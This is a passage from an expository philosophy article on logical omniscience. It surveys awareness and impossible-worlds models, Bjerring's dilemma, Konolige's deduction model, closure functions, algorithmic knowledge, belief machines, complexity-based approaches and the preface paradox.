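Awareness can only remove beliefs, so, as in the standard model, nobody can believe both "91 is prime" and its negation unless R is empty. If the modeller empties R, the mathematician implicitly believes every sentence, and A(w) can contain just the ones they would assert. But then the worlds play no part in determining what the mathematician explicitly believes.

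### When the two models are equivalent

Halpern and Pucella state a theorem that relies on this device of emptying R, and they credit it to earlier work by Heinrich Wansing and by Fagin and colleagues. For any finite set F of sentences and any set G of sentences that is consistent in propositional logic, there is an awareness model, and also an impossible-worlds model, with a possible world where the agent believes exactly the sentences in F and every sentence in G is true. For these two kinds of model, F can also be infinite.

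In the awareness model, if R is empty and A(w) is F, the agent believes exactly the sentences in F. The same is true in the impossible-worlds model if R contains just one impossible world, whose list is F. Since F could be empty, contain a contradiction, or be a random selection of sentences, no special law of belief holds in all such models.

The theorem says that the models are equally expressive, but it depends on letting the agent in an awareness model rule out every world. Halpern and Pucella also work out what happens under stricter requirements. For beliefs that are not themselves about what the agent believes, their results come to this:

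| What R must contain | Possible sets of beliefs with awareness | Possible sets of beliefs with impossible worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any set | Any set |
| At least one world of some kind | Any consistent set | Any set |
| At least one possible world | Any consistent set | Any consistent set |

The models differ in the second row. An awareness model has only possible worlds, so requiring at least one world in R forces the agent's beliefs to be consistent. An impossible-worlds model can meet the requirement with an impossible world, so the agent's beliefs can still be inconsistent.

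Under the third requirement, the models still differ over beliefs about one's own beliefs. With impossible worlds, an agent who believes that they believe φ always believes φ. With awareness, the agent can be wrong about this, because A may include φ at the worlds in R but not at the actual world. This difference disappears if R has to contain every possible world in the model, including the actual one. The same laws then hold in both models, namely propositional logic and the principle that whatever the agent believes is true.

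With probability, the second row always applies, because the probabilities of the worlds in R must add up to 1, so R can't be empty. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the worlds in R where it is true. Halpern and Pucella prove that all the usual laws of probability remain valid in awareness models. For example, equivalent sentences have the same probability, and the probabilities of φ and ¬φ add up to 1. With impossible worlds these laws fail, and the only general limit on a sentence's probability is that it lies between 0 and 1.

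Suppose that in Zoe's model w₂ has probability 0.7 and the impossible world i has probability 0.3. Then "if h, then ¬d" is true at both worlds and has probability 1, while the equivalent sentence "if d, then ¬h" is true only at w₂ and has probability 0.7. The probability of d is 0 and that of ¬d is 0.7, so they sum to 0.7 instead of 1. An impossible world with both d and ¬d on its list could raise such a sum above 1. No choice of A would produce these numbers in an awareness model, because A filters beliefs without changing probabilities.

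Halpern and Pucella point out that this doesn't matter if the numbers are meant as objective probabilities, since equivalent sentences are equally probable. It matters if the numbers represent how likely the agent thinks something is, because the agent may not notice that two sentences are equivalent. Impossible worlds are better for representing what the agent thinks, but they allow far too much. For example, they allow an agent to think "there is a hen and a dog" more probable than "there is a hen".

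### Competence without omniscience

Models of belief have the same excess of freedom. An unrestricted model of either kind can represent someone who believes "it is snowing and it is cold" but doesn't believe that it is snowing. People do occasionally make such mistakes, but a theory in which they are no more surprising than missing a deep theorem will not explain much behaviour.

Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, give the example of someone who is about to go out and sees heavy snow. This person believes that they should wear a winter jacket if it snows heavily, and puts one on. To explain this, we have to mention the person's ability to draw a simple conclusion, as well as the two beliefs and the wish to stay healthy. Bjerring and Skipper propose a test for this ability. When q follows trivially from what someone believes, we ask them whether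 q is true and see whether they can immediately answer yes.

Rasmussen places two demands on a model of limited reasoners. The first is that their knowledge should not be closed under any non-trivial law of logic. Even a rule as simple as joining two sentences with "and" will, after enough uses, produce sentences too long for anyone to have considered. The second is that an agent who knows the premises of a valid inference and the relevant rule can draw the conclusion, given enough resources. The two demands are compatible because the first concerns what the agent already knows and the second concerns what the agent can do, but it is difficult to meet both by choosing the right set of worlds.

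### Bjerring's dilemma

An obvious idea is to admit only impossible worlds whose contradictions are hard to find. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in a letter that he could reason about "subtly impossible situations" and reject blatantly impossible ones, but did not understand the distinction. Bjerring's *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* makes the distinction precise. It calls a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent if at most one application of a rule of inference yields some sentence and its negation, and subtly inconsistent if deriving such a pair takes more.

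Bjerring then proves that this idea fails for complete worlds, which contain either A or ¬A for every sentence A. Every impossible complete world is blatantly impossible. For example, the set containing A, B, "if A, then (if B, then C)" and ¬C is only subtly inconsistent, because reaching C takes two steps. But a complete world that contains these four sentences must also contain either "if B, then C" or its negation. If it contains "if B, then C", one step from B gives C, which contradicts ¬C. If it contains the negation, one step from A gives "if B, then C", which contradicts that negation. The same reasoning applies to longer proofs because, for every intermediate step, a complete world contains either that step or its negation.

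The theorem leaves room for partial worlds, which say nothing either way about some sentences. The world i in Zoe's model is partial. It contains no contradiction, and its only fault is that ¬d is missing. But someone who overlooks ¬d is overlooking a one-step consequence, so a modeller who wants competent agents will want to exclude worlds like i too. The full dilemma covers partial worlds as well, and Bjerring and Skipper give it in this form:

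1. If impossible worlds need not obey any rules, some of them contain the premises of a trivial inference without its conclusion. Nothing then prevents an agent from missing that conclusion.
2. To rule this out, suppose that every world contains all the trivial consequences of what it contains, where at least a single application of a simple rule counts as trivial.
3. A proof is a chain of such applications. If a world contains the premises, it contains the first line derived from them, and therefore the second, and so on to the last.
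4. So every world contains everything provable from its contents, and an agent who believes the premises of a proof believes its conclusion, however long the proof is.

An unconstrained agent may therefore be incompetent, and an agent whose worlds are closed under trivial steps is omniscient.

A calculation with many easy steps illustrates the third premise. A sequence starts with 27. Each even number is followed by half that number, and each odd number by three times that number plus one. The sequence begins 27, 82, 41, 124, 62, and it reaches 1 after 111 steps, having climbed as high as 9,232. Each line of the calculation ("82 is in the sequence", "41 is in the sequence") follows from the one before by one step of simple arithmetic. If someone who had just learned the rules believed every trivial consequence of their beliefs, they would already believe that 1 is in the sequence.

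Most people would say "I don't know". So there must be a first line they don't believe. They believe the line before it, so they don't believe something that follows by one easy step. This argument doesn't depend on worlds, so it applies just as well to awareness sets or to a plain list of beliefs.

A modeller could instead close impossible worlds under a weaker logic. Rasmussen discusses a version in which a sentence and its negation have independent truth values. Zoe could then believe h and "if h, then ¬d" without believing ¬d. But she would still believe every consequence that the weaker logic allows, however remote, including the conjunction of any two of her beliefs. The weaker logic also doesn't describe how limited reasoners think. As Bjerring and Skipper observe, a computer program that searches for proofs in classical logic reasons classically until it runs out of time.

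### Is there a definite point where competence ends?

Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, accepts that everyone who is not omniscient misses some trivial consequence of what they know, and calls each such case an epistemic oversight. But Jago argues that it is never determinate which consequence they miss, and compares this to the vagueness of words such as "greedy". A party guest who takes 3 sweets is not greedy and one who takes 1,000 is, but nobody can name the number at which greed begins. Likewise, the person who knows the rules of the sequence knows that it contains 82 and doesn't know that it contains 1, but we can't correctly say at which line their knowledge ends.

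Jago supports this with a formal model. Each impossible world makes some sentences true and others false, and may leave some without a truth value. Its rank is the size of the smallest proof that those sentences cannot have those truth values together. A world that makes A and "if A, then B" true and B false has rank 3. One that makes "if A, then B" and ¬B true and ¬A false has rank 5, because the proof is larger. Worlds of very low rank are too obviously impossible to take seriously, but the cut-off is vague.

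Suppose the cut-off excludes worlds of rank 3. Then no remaining world makes A and "if A, then B" true and B false, but some may leave B without a truth value. Because of these worlds, the agent may fail to know B. Jago treats it as vague which worlds the agent has ruled out. If none of the remaining worlds makes B false, one acceptable way of making the boundary precise also excludes the worlds where B has no truth value, and the agent then knows B. This gives Jago's theorem that if an agent determinately knows some premises and B follows from them trivially, it is never determinate that the agent doesn't know B. Caret's *Simple Semantics for Logics of Indeterminate Epistemic Closure* develops a simpler version without a metaphysics of impossible worlds, so one can accept the indeterminacy without accepting Jago's account of what such worlds are.

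Bjerring and Skipper reply with the example of a simple machine. It stores p₁, "if p₁, then p₂", "if p₂, then p₃" and so on, and can apply modus ponens (the rule that takes A and "if A, then B" to B) only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂, which is not in its store, so what it misses is determinate. Jago could answer that belief includes whatever one would assent to if asked, and the machine would assent to p₂. But it would then miss p₃, which takes a second application, so the boundary moves by one step and stays just as sharp. Jago's view is more plausible for people, who have no fixed limit on how many steps they can take.

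Even for people, saying that their lack of belief was indeterminate doesn't explain why they give the right answers. Bjerring and Skipper imagine asking someone about each trivial consequence of their beliefs in turn. The person says yes every time, although they did not believe all of these consequences at the start. The natural explanation is that each question prompts the person to make an inference.

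### Counting the steps

Dynamic logics allow an agent to miss trivial consequences of its beliefs, and describe its competence as the ability to move from one state of belief to another. In the 1990s Ho Ngoc Duc introduced a logic with an operator meaning "after some course of reasoning". Agents in this logic can eventually derive every truth of propositional logic, but the operator doesn't indicate how long the reasoning takes.

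Rasmussen's logic adds the missing detail by naming each rule and giving it a cost, such as the time it takes to apply. If Zoe knows h and "if h, then ¬d", she knows ¬d after applying modus ponens at cost μ, but she may not know it before then. The cost of a conclusion that requires three rules is the sum of their costs. Rasmussen proves that the agent's knowledge is not automatically closed under any inference rule and that the agent can use every rule it has, which meets both demands. However, the axioms assume that the agent never forgets anything and that the facts don't change while the agent is thinking. Rasmussen also left describing the logic in terms of worlds for later work.

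Bjerring and Skipper do describe their logic in terms of worlds. They write ⟨n⟩Bφ for "the agent believes φ after some n steps of reasoning". This is true when, at every world in R, φ follows within n steps from what is true there. In effect, reasoning replaces each impossible world with one that has a longer list of truths, while possible worlds stay as they are. One step can add ¬d to the list at i, which consists of h and "if h, then ¬d". Since ¬d was already true at w₂, it is then true throughout R, and Zoe believes it.

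Their main theorem is that if q follows from some premises within n steps, and the agent can reach those premises in m₁, …, mₖ steps respectively, then the agent can reach q in m₁ + … + mₖ + n steps. For example, someone who can reach p in one step and "if p, then q" in two can reach q in four, because modus ponens adds one more.

Suppose a person can easily do three steps at a time and has just learned the rules of the sequence. They can immediately say that 82, 41 and 124 are in it, but not that 1 is. A questioner could lead them to 1 with 37 questions, each three steps further on, because every answer becomes a new belief to reason from. This account roughly matches how people behave, and it is a clear advance on choosing a fixed set of beliefs and calling it competent.

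The weak point is the word "some" in "some n steps". In the sequence, only one next step is sensible, but someone looking for a proof usually has many. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are ten billion routes, and perhaps only one leads to the theorem. Bjerring and Skipper say that an agent can immediately form a belief in anything that follows within n steps, which is reasonable when n is two or three, or when the route is obvious. For longer proofs, the existence of a route doesn't explain how the agent finds it, and the logic doesn't represent the search.

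It also has no way to represent slips. A person working through the sequence may multiply 27 by 3 and get 71 without following any general rule that gives that answer. In both logics, an agent who reasons with sound rules draws only conclusions that follow from its premises, so its false beliefs must come from something other than those rules.

Contradictory beliefs raise a further difficulty. Bjerring and Skipper allow them in their model but leave open how an agent should react on discovering them. If the mathematician who accepts both statements about 91 can use disjunction introduction and disjunctive syllogism, "4 is prime" is only two steps away. A mathematician who can easily perform two steps therefore counts as able to conclude at once that 4 is prime, and just as easily that it is not. The same holds for any other sentence, although the mathematician does not yet believe them all.

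## Giving the agent its own rules or its own algorithm

The mathematician needs both disjunction introduction and disjunctive syllogism to derive "4 is prime" from the two statements about 91. A modeller can block this derivation by listing the rules each agent uses. If disjunction introduction is not on the mathematician's list, the derivation fails at its first step, and the mathematician can believe both statements without concluding anything about 4.

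### Stored sentences and missing rules

Kurt Konolige proposed such a model in *A Deductive Model of Belief* (1983). An agent has a set of stored sentences, called base beliefs, and a set of deduction rules. It believes every sentence it can derive from the base beliefs by applying its rules any number of times. The rules must be sound, meaning they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. They need not be complete, so the agent may be unable to derive some consequences of its base beliefs.

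Konolige's later paper *Belief and Incompleteness*, which Moore (1985) included in the technical report *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, gives the example of a student who has to solve an equation of the form x + a = b. Suppose the student believes that x + 14 = 91 and that 91 − 14 = 77. A student who knows the rule that you can subtract the same number from both sides can conclude that x = 77, but one who never learned it can't, even with more time or paper. In the deduction model, the second student believes the premises but not the conclusion, because the rule is missing. In a possible-worlds model, that student already believes that x = 77, because it is true in every world where the premises are true.

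The difference matters most when agents reason about each other. In a puzzle that Konolige adapts, a king paints a white dot on the forehead of each of three advisers and tells them that at least one dot is white. Each can see the other two dots but not his own. The first says he doesn't know the colour of his dot, and then the second says the same. In the classic version, the third works out that his own dot is white. He reasons that if it were black, the second could have argued, "If mine were black too, the first would have seen two black dots and known that his was white. He didn't know, so mine is white." But the second didn't know, so the third's dot must be white.

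In Konolige's version, the third adviser says that he doesn't know either, but that he would if the second were wiser. He suspects that the second never considered what the first would have said if the second's own dot were black. If so, the second adviser's "I don't know" is no evidence about the third adviser's dot. We can't describe this suspicion in a model where every agent believes all the consequences of its beliefs and assumes that the others do too. In the deduction model, the third adviser can have beliefs about which rules the second one has.

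The second adviser may also have the right rules and plenty of time, but mistakenly ignore the first man's answer as irrelevant, along with the truly irrelevant rumour that the first man is scheming to marry the king's daughter. A modeller who assumes closure and then adds this oversight will describe the second adviser as both believing and not believing that his dot is white, which is a contradiction in the description rather than in the adviser's beliefs.

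A shortage of time is harder to represent in the deduction model. *Belief and Incompleteness* opens with a conversation between two chess-playing programs. One establishes that the other knows the rules of chess, and infers that it must know whether White can force a win. The other agrees after some thought, and they decide there is no reason to play. The rules settle the question because chess is finite, since a game is drawn after fifty moves without a pawn move or a capture. But no computer could search all the possible games.

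The player already has the rule the search needs, because working out the position after a legal move is trivial and the whole search consists of such steps. Agents in the deduction model apply their rules without limit, so a player with this rule gets the entire tree of games. To keep the player ignorant, the modeller has to weaken the rules, for instance by restricting them to positions at most three moves away from the one on the board. The player would then need a new rule to look four moves ahead, even though they would only be thinking for longer.

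Andrew Haas also treated beliefs as stored sentences, but thought that a theory should take account of the problem an agent is working on. In an example from *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge* (1983), John knows that Mary's phone number is 5766 and that Bill has the same number. If John is trying to find out Bill's number, we can expect him to infer that it is 5766. Otherwise he may never combine the two facts. Haas warned against letting inference run automatically. If John believes that snow is white, he may well believe that he believes it, but repeating this step 500 times produces a sentence too long to read.

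Konolige proved that the logic of the deduction model reduces to a possible-worlds logic when the agents' rules are complete, so the standard model is a special case of the deduction model. The deduction model also allows any set of base beliefs, including a contradictory one, and what the agent infers from a contradiction depends on its rules.

### Closure functions and Alice's restaurant

Konolige allows an agent's inference rules to be incomplete but requires them to be sound. Linda Gutsche's *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents* (2026) drops the soundness requirement. One of its examples is someone who pays €10 a month for a subscription that takes 50% off everything, spends only €100 a year on purchases, and believes that the subscription saves money. The person hasn't worked out that the subscription costs €120 a year and saves at most €100.

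Gutsche gives each agent a function Cn, which takes a set X of sentences and returns the set of everything that the agent can infer from X. The function can differ from agent to agent, and it has to meet only three conditions:

- **Extensivity:** Cn(X) contains everything in X.
- **Idempotence:** Cn(Cn(X)) = Cn(X), so the agent gets nothing new by reasoning again from its own conclusions.
- **Monotonicity:** if Y contains everything in X, then Cn(Y) contains everything in Cn(X), so extra information never removes a conclusion.

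A function with these properties is called a closure function. If B is the set of sentences the agent has stored, the agent explicitly believes the members of B and implicitly believes the members of Cn(B). "Implicit belief" here means what this agent can infer, which may leave out some logical consequences of B and include sentences that don't follow from B.

For example, suppose someone treats any number between 6 and 100 as prime if it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Konolige's model excludes this rule because it is unsound, but a closure function can include it. The rule gives the right answer for 89 and 97, and explains why a person might think 91 is prime.

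Gutsche's main result concerns agents whose inferences match a complete logic of belief, which includes all the laws of propositional logic, modus ponens, and closure under believed implication. A possible-worlds model can represent exactly these agents. Modelling an agent who reasons less completely, or unsoundly, requires a different closure function.

Gutsche's Alice and her friend Bob sort restaurants by price, each by their own standards. Alice has four beliefs about one restaurant:

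1. It is cheap by her standards.
2. It is not both cheap and expensive by her standards.
3. If it is cheap by her standards, it is cheap by Bob's.
4. If it is cheap by Bob's standards, it is expensive by hers.

She might hold the fourth belief because every place that Bob has called cheap struck her as expensive. The four beliefs are inconsistent. Beliefs 1 and 3 imply that the restaurant is cheap by Bob's standards. Adding belief 4 implies that it is expensive by hers, which 1 and 2 rule out.

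Gutsche suggests that Alice misses this because she never uses 3 and 4 together. She uses 3 to predict what Bob will say and 4 to interpret what he has said. In the first version of this idea, her only rules are modus ponens and chaining, which combines "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" into "if A, then C", and she doesn't chain 3 with 4. This restriction is too weak, because modus ponens takes her from 1 and 3 to "cheap by Bob's standards", and applying it again with 4 takes her to "expensive by my standards". She then believes that the restaurant is cheap and that it is expensive, and she avoids believing a flat contradiction only because she has no rule for combining the two beliefs.

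The second version works better. Alice considers two questions, one about how the restaurant fits her own categories and one about how it fits Bob's. She applies a rule only if its premises and conclusion all bear on the same question. Under the first question, she infers from 1 and 2 that the restaurant is not expensive by her standards. Under the second, she infers from 1 and 3 that it is cheap by Bob's. She never makes the problematic inference because it goes from a fact about Bob's categories to one about hers, and so belongs to neither question.

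If something later makes Alice consider 3 and 4 together, Gutsche would represent this by giving her a new closure function and then repairing her beliefs. Inconsistencies can also disappear without anyone noticing them. Gutsche cites experiments by the computer scientist Jérôme Euzenat in which artificial agents classified objects in different ways and corrected their beliefs about each other's categories whenever communication failed. When the agents eventually used all of these beliefs, the beliefs always ended up consistent.

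Closure functions must be idempotent, so they cannot describe a reasoner who stops after a few steps. For example, Bjerring and Skipper's simple machine can apply modus ponens only once, so it can infer p₂ from its stored sentences but not p₃. If we add p₂ to the store, it can infer p₃, so Cn(Cn(X)) is larger than Cn(X). Gutsche mentions that one could replace closure functions with arbitrary functions.

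### An algorithm that can say "don't know"

Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi had already taken roughly that course in 1994, with an approach called algorithmic knowledge. As Halpern and Pucella describe it, the agent has an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or, if it can't settle the matter, "?". The agent knows φ if and only if the algorithm returns "Yes" for φ. In the 1994 version, the algorithm also receives a description of the information available to the agent, so its answers can change as the agent learns more.

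The definition does not require the algorithm's answers to be right, so "know" is used loosely here. Soundness is an optional condition. A sound algorithm returns "Yes" only for sentences that are true in every world the agent has not ruled out, and "No" only for sentences that are false in at least one of those worlds. This condition on "No" is much weaker than the informal explanation, in which "No" means that the agent can compute that φ is false. If Zoe has ruled out neither the worlds with a dog nor the worlds without one, a sound algorithm may return "No" for "there is a dog", even if there is one.

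Suppose an algorithm tests whether a number between 6 and 100 is prime by trying 2, 3 and 5 as divisors. It returns "No" if one of them divides the number and "?" otherwise, so it returns "?" for 91. The algorithm is sound if arithmetic holds in every world and the agent has not ruled out every world. If we replace "?" with "Yes", it becomes unsound and reproduces the mathematician's mistake.

With a sound algorithm, the model works much like the awareness model, since the agent knows a sentence when it is true in all the remaining worlds and the algorithm returns "Yes" for it. But unlike a bare awareness set, the algorithm explains why some sentences pass the filter and others don't.

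If the algorithm need not be sound, Halpern and Pucella's theorem about arbitrary sets of beliefs also covers algorithmic knowledge, provided that the set is finite or some program can decide which sentences belong to it. The agent could know "91 is prime", "91 is not prime" and nothing else. An awareness model can represent such an agent only by ruling out every world. An algorithmic knowledge model doesn't have to, because the algorithm's answers don't depend on the worlds.

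### ASK and TELL

The algorithmic model has no account of how an agent takes in new information. Kaplan and Schubert supplied one in *A computational model of belief* (2000). Each agent has a "belief machine", which is always in some state and starts in a state S₀. Two functions describe how it works:

- ASK(S, φ) is "yes" or "no", depending on whether an agent whose machine is in state S believes φ.
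- TELL(S, φ) is the state that the machine moves to from S when it receives the sentence φ.

ASK must answer in finite time. Since its only answers are "yes" and "no", a "no" means that the agent does not believe φ, not that it believes ¬φ. The machine can store information in any form, including diagrams.

Kaplan and Schubert want the machine to cover only what a person can see without conscious effort. Most people can say at once whether Copenhagen is north of Rome, and would claim to have known the answer for years even if they had never considered the question. But they have to stop and think about whether 97 is prime, or whether the full names of Lincoln's and Kennedy's assassins are equally long. They then work out the answer by other means and enter it into the machine, which counts as a change of belief.

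One of Kaplan and Schubert's examples is a machine that keeps a list of simple statements and "or" statements. It answers "yes" if each part of the query follows from a single item on the list. Suppose Zoe has this machine, and it receives "there is a hen" and "if there is a hen, there is no dog", which is equivalent to "there is no hen or there is no dog". The machine answers "yes" when asked whether there is a hen or a dog, because that follows from the first item alone. It answers "no" when asked whether there is no dog, because that follows only from the two items together.

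Before the machine stores a new sentence, it checks whether it already believes the negation. If it does, it deletes something, giving up older information before newer. When it receives "91 is prime" and later "91 is not prime", it drops the first. Suppose Zoe now sees a dog. The machine doesn't believe that there is no dog, so it stores "there is a dog" without deleting anything. Its three beliefs are inconsistent, but it still answers "no" when asked whether there is a cow. So it catches obvious contradictions and misses less obvious ones, as people often do.

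TELL can also reject a sentence. In *Logic for a Lifetime* (1994), the computer scientist Donald Perlis describes accepting a television forecaster's report that the temperature fell to one degree below zero, but not a four-year-old's claim that Bill Clinton is six feet eight inches tall, because the child often exaggerates and the news would surely have mentioned it. Perlis argues that deciding what to accept takes the same common-sense reasoning as everything else, so a model shouldn't switch reasoning off while it updates beliefs. TELL can include such reasoning, since it can be any computation, but the example machine is much cruder. Perlis considers someone whose combination for a lock fails and who then tries variations, such as reversing the numbers. That person has to remember the combination they no longer trust, whereas the machine would delete it.

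### Predicting beliefs by simulation

If Mary sees dark clouds and hears thunder, we can guess that she expects rain, because we would expect it ourselves in her place. Kaplan and Schubert ask when such guesses are reliable. They assume that everyone has the same belief machine, so that people's beliefs differ only because they have learned different things. Under their rule of simulation, if Mary believes φ₁, …, φₙ, and a fresh machine that receives these sentences answers "yes" to ψ, we can conclude that Mary believes ψ.

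Mary may also have learned things we don't know about, which might have led her to a different view. Three constraints rule this out. They use the idea of a smooth sequence of inputs (Kaplan and Schubert call it "monotonically acceptable"), in which the machine comes to believe each sentence as it arrives and never gives up an earlier belief.

1. **Closure:** receiving a sentence it already believes does not change what the machine believes.
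2. **Finite basis:** whatever state the machine is in, some smooth sequence of inputs to a fresh machine produces the same beliefs.
3. **Commutativity:** a smooth sequence stays smooth in any other order, and produces the same beliefs.

Under these constraints, simulation is reliable. By the second constraint, some smooth sequence χ₁, …, χₘ would give a fresh machine exactly Mary's beliefs. These include φ₁, …, φₙ, so by the first constraint we can add those sentences at the end without changing anything. By the third, we can move them to the front. After the machine has received φ₁, …, φₙ, it believes ψ, as we found in our simulation. The χs that follow can't remove this belief, because the sequence is smooth. At the end the machine has exactly Mary's beliefs, so Mary believes ψ.

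The same constraints support a negative rule. If a fresh machine receives some sentences and does not end up believing all of them, then nobody believes all of them at once.

Kaplan and Schubert state that their example machine satisfies all three constraints, but Zoe's case shows that it violates the third, commutativity. The machine accepted the hen, then the neighbour's remark, then the dog, and kept all three. If it receives the hen and the dog first, it already believes the negation of the neighbour's remark when the remark arrives, so it detects a contradiction and deletes the hen. By the negative rule, nobody could then hold the three beliefs together, yet Zoe does. The theorem is unaffected, and a simpler machine that stores everything it receives does meet the constraints. But people also often notice a conflict when they learn facts in one order and miss it in another, and commutativity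 rules this out.

Simulation also fails for machines that jump to conclusions. Such a machine believes that Tweety can fly when it hears that Tweety is a bird, and drops that belief when it hears that Tweety is an ostrich. If all we know is that Mary thinks Tweety is a bird, our simulation predicts that she thinks Tweety can fly, which is wrong if she also knows that Tweety is an ostrich. Kaplan and Schubert developed a different form of simulation for these machines. The original form can also fail for machines that report their own ignorance. If we give a fresh machine one fact, it correctly reports that it does not believe some second fact, but Mary may well believe that second fact.

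The assumption that everyone has the same machine seems to rule out the king's second adviser. Kaplan and Schubert reply that a machine can learn new methods of inference, so two people with the same machine may still reason differently. The assumption can then stand, but simulating the adviser requires knowing what he has learned about reasoning as well as about dots.

The closure constraint also creates a problem. In the sequence that starts with 27, suppose that a machine always believes the next line after receiving any line. If it already believes "82 is in the sequence", receiving that sentence changes nothing, so it must already believe "41 is in the sequence". The same argument applies to every later line, so the machine believes that 1 is in the sequence before anyone has done the calculation. A machine that satisfies the constraint but doesn't already believe this must fail at some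 single easy step, even on receiving the line before it. Bjerring's dilemma therefore applies to belief machines too, however complicated they are.

### Knowing how to compute

None of these models gives a general reason why some consequences are easy to reach and others are hard. Computational complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A method counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

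In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applies this to an example of Stalnaker's. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, perhaps by noticing that the product is 40² − 3². Far fewer can quickly give the prime factors of 1591, though the answer contains the same information. On Aaronson's account, knowing an answer often means having a good method for a whole family of questions, and a person may have a fast method for multiplication but not for factorisation.

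Aaronson uses axioms that Alan Cobham proposed in 1965 to show that an agent closed under such abilities does not become omniscient in a new way, able to compute anything quickly. Under these axioms, addition and multiplication are efficiently computable. If two functions are efficiently computable, so is the result of applying one after the other, and a further axiom permits a limited amount of repetition. The smallest set of functions that satisfies all the axioms is exactly the set computable in polynomial time. It excludes exponentiation, because the answer may be too long to write down efficiently. Later researchers reached the same set without one of the axioms, which can seem to assume the result because it supplies a function whose output length is roughly the square of its input length.

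The approach explains why nobody who knows the rules of chess can play perfectly on boards of every size. Perfect play on an n × n board is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and theorists have proved, without relying on any conjecture, that some of those problems have no polynomial-time solution.

But the ordinary board is 8 × 8. Perfect play on it would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, and because that number is fixed, the task counts as efficient under the theory. Aaronson acknowledges this objection and answers that results about growth are usually a good guide to particular cases, though nobody fully understands why.

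Parikh objects that any truth is an axiom of some sound system, and so has a one-line proof there. The same objection applies to algorithms. A program that always prints "yes" and one that always prints "no" are both extremely fast, and one of them gives the right answer about Goldbach's conjecture. So no single yes-or-no question is hard in the sense of complexity theory.

Aaronson gives a partial reply. A person asked whether 432,150 is composite (not prime) might treat it as a member of the family of large numbers, for which the question is hard for people, or of the family of large numbers ending in 0, for which it is easy. Aaronson suggests that what matters is whether the person has a fast method for some family and recognises that the question belongs to it. Someone can have a program that prints "yes" without recognising that it answers Goldbach's question correctly. This seems right,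 but the reply now depends mostly on recognition, which complexity theory doesn't explain. Aaronson says that the theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, except in the limiting case where questions grow without bound.

### Rules an agent cannot break

Konolige's and Gutsche's models let the modeller choose how weak an agent's rules are, but the agent then follows those rules perfectly. The person who tests numbers by dividing by 2, 3 and 5 must also conclude that 49 and 77 are prime, although most real people who think that 91 is prime would never say that 49 is. Storing "49 = 7 × 7" does not block the conclusion that 49 is prime, because extra information never removes a conclusion (monotonicity).

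The modeller can write an exception for 49 into the rule. But someone may also apply modus ponens correctly all morning and miss one instance after lunch. If the modeller removes modus ponens, the modelled person can't make any of the morning's inferences. If the modeller keeps it but excludes every instance the person misses, the rule becomes a list of the inferences the person happened to make.

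An arbitrary function from questions to answers has no such difficulty, because its answer to one question doesn't constrain its answer to another. It can return "prime" for 91 and "not prime" for 49, or give the right answer to a question when every rule the agent knows leads to the wrong one. An unsound knowledge algorithm has this freedom, and so does Charlesworth's function from questions to first answers. But with this freedom, we can no longer predict one answer from others. Kaplan and Schubert could show what Mary believes only by restricting how her machine's answers depend on its inputs. Without some such restriction, we can't infer from her belief that there is thunder whether she expects rain.

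## Holding inconsistent beliefs without believing everything

The mathematician who said that 91 is prime, and later that it is not, was wrong one of those times. In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author whose beliefs can't all be true, even though there seems to be a good reason for each. The author has checked every claim in a new book and believes it, but also knows that such books nearly always contain mistakes, and so admits in the preface that at least one claim in the main text is false.

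### The preface paradox

Suppose that the book makes 100 claims, that the author gives each a probability of 0.99, and that the claims are independent, so learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. The probability that all 100 are true is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the probability of at least one error is about 0.63. That may seem too low for the author to believe there is an error, but with 300 such claims the probability rises to about 0.95.

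The paradox is an argument from these facts:

1. The author rationally believes each of the 100 claims.
2. The author rationally believes that at least one of the 100 claims is false.
3. These 101 beliefs can't all be true.
4. So a person's beliefs can be rational one by one and inconsistent together.

Any 100 of the author's 101 beliefs could all be true together. To reach a contradiction, the author has to join all 100 claims into a single conjunction, which the preface denies. Each added claim makes the conjunction slightly less probable. The first ten claims are all true with probability 0.90, and the first fifty with probability 0.61. The standard model closes beliefs under conjunction despite this drop, so it represents this careful author as believing every sentence in the language.

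### Is the author rational?

Littlejohn, in *Are there counterexamples to the consistency principle?*, defends the author with another example. Someone receives 100 letters from reliable relatives, each reporting a different death, and is 95% confident in each report. The expected number of false reports is five. It still seems reasonable to believe every letter, since otherwise we could hardly believe anything we are told. Then a reliable source adds that exactly one of the letters is wrong, without saying which. The recipient's beliefs are now inconsistent, but their confidence in each letter should rise from 95% to 99%. Littlejohn argues that it would be odd if the recipient had to give up the beliefs after learning something that makes each of them more likely to be true.

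Littlejohn chose deaths partly to block the reply that the recipient should only be highly confident of each death, without believing in it outright. The letters make it reasonable to grieve, and a person who grieves believes the death has happened, whereas someone who only thinks it likely fears that it has. High probability alone doesn't justify attitudes like grief or blame. If all but one of the prisoners in a crowded yard attacked a guard, any given prisoner is very probably guilty, but it isn't reasonable to blame that prisoner on the numbers alone. Littlejohn thinks it is rational to believe the letters but not to believe the prisoner is guilty, because a person can gain knowledge from a letter but not from a head count.

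Defenders of consistency usually agree that the recipient may believe all 100 letters at first, so they have to explain why news of a single error changes this. The philosopher Martin Smith holds that evidence supports a belief when, given that evidence, it would take a special explanation for the belief to be false. A false report of a death would normally need one. But once the recipient knows that one letter is wrong, an error in any particular letter needs no more explanation than an error in any other, so none of the letters supports belief any more. This view is coherent, but it has an unattractive result. If the letters are independent, the chance that all 100 were right was only about 0.6% even before the news. The news removes that small chance and cuts the expected number of errors from five to one, yet the recipient must now stop believing any of the letters.

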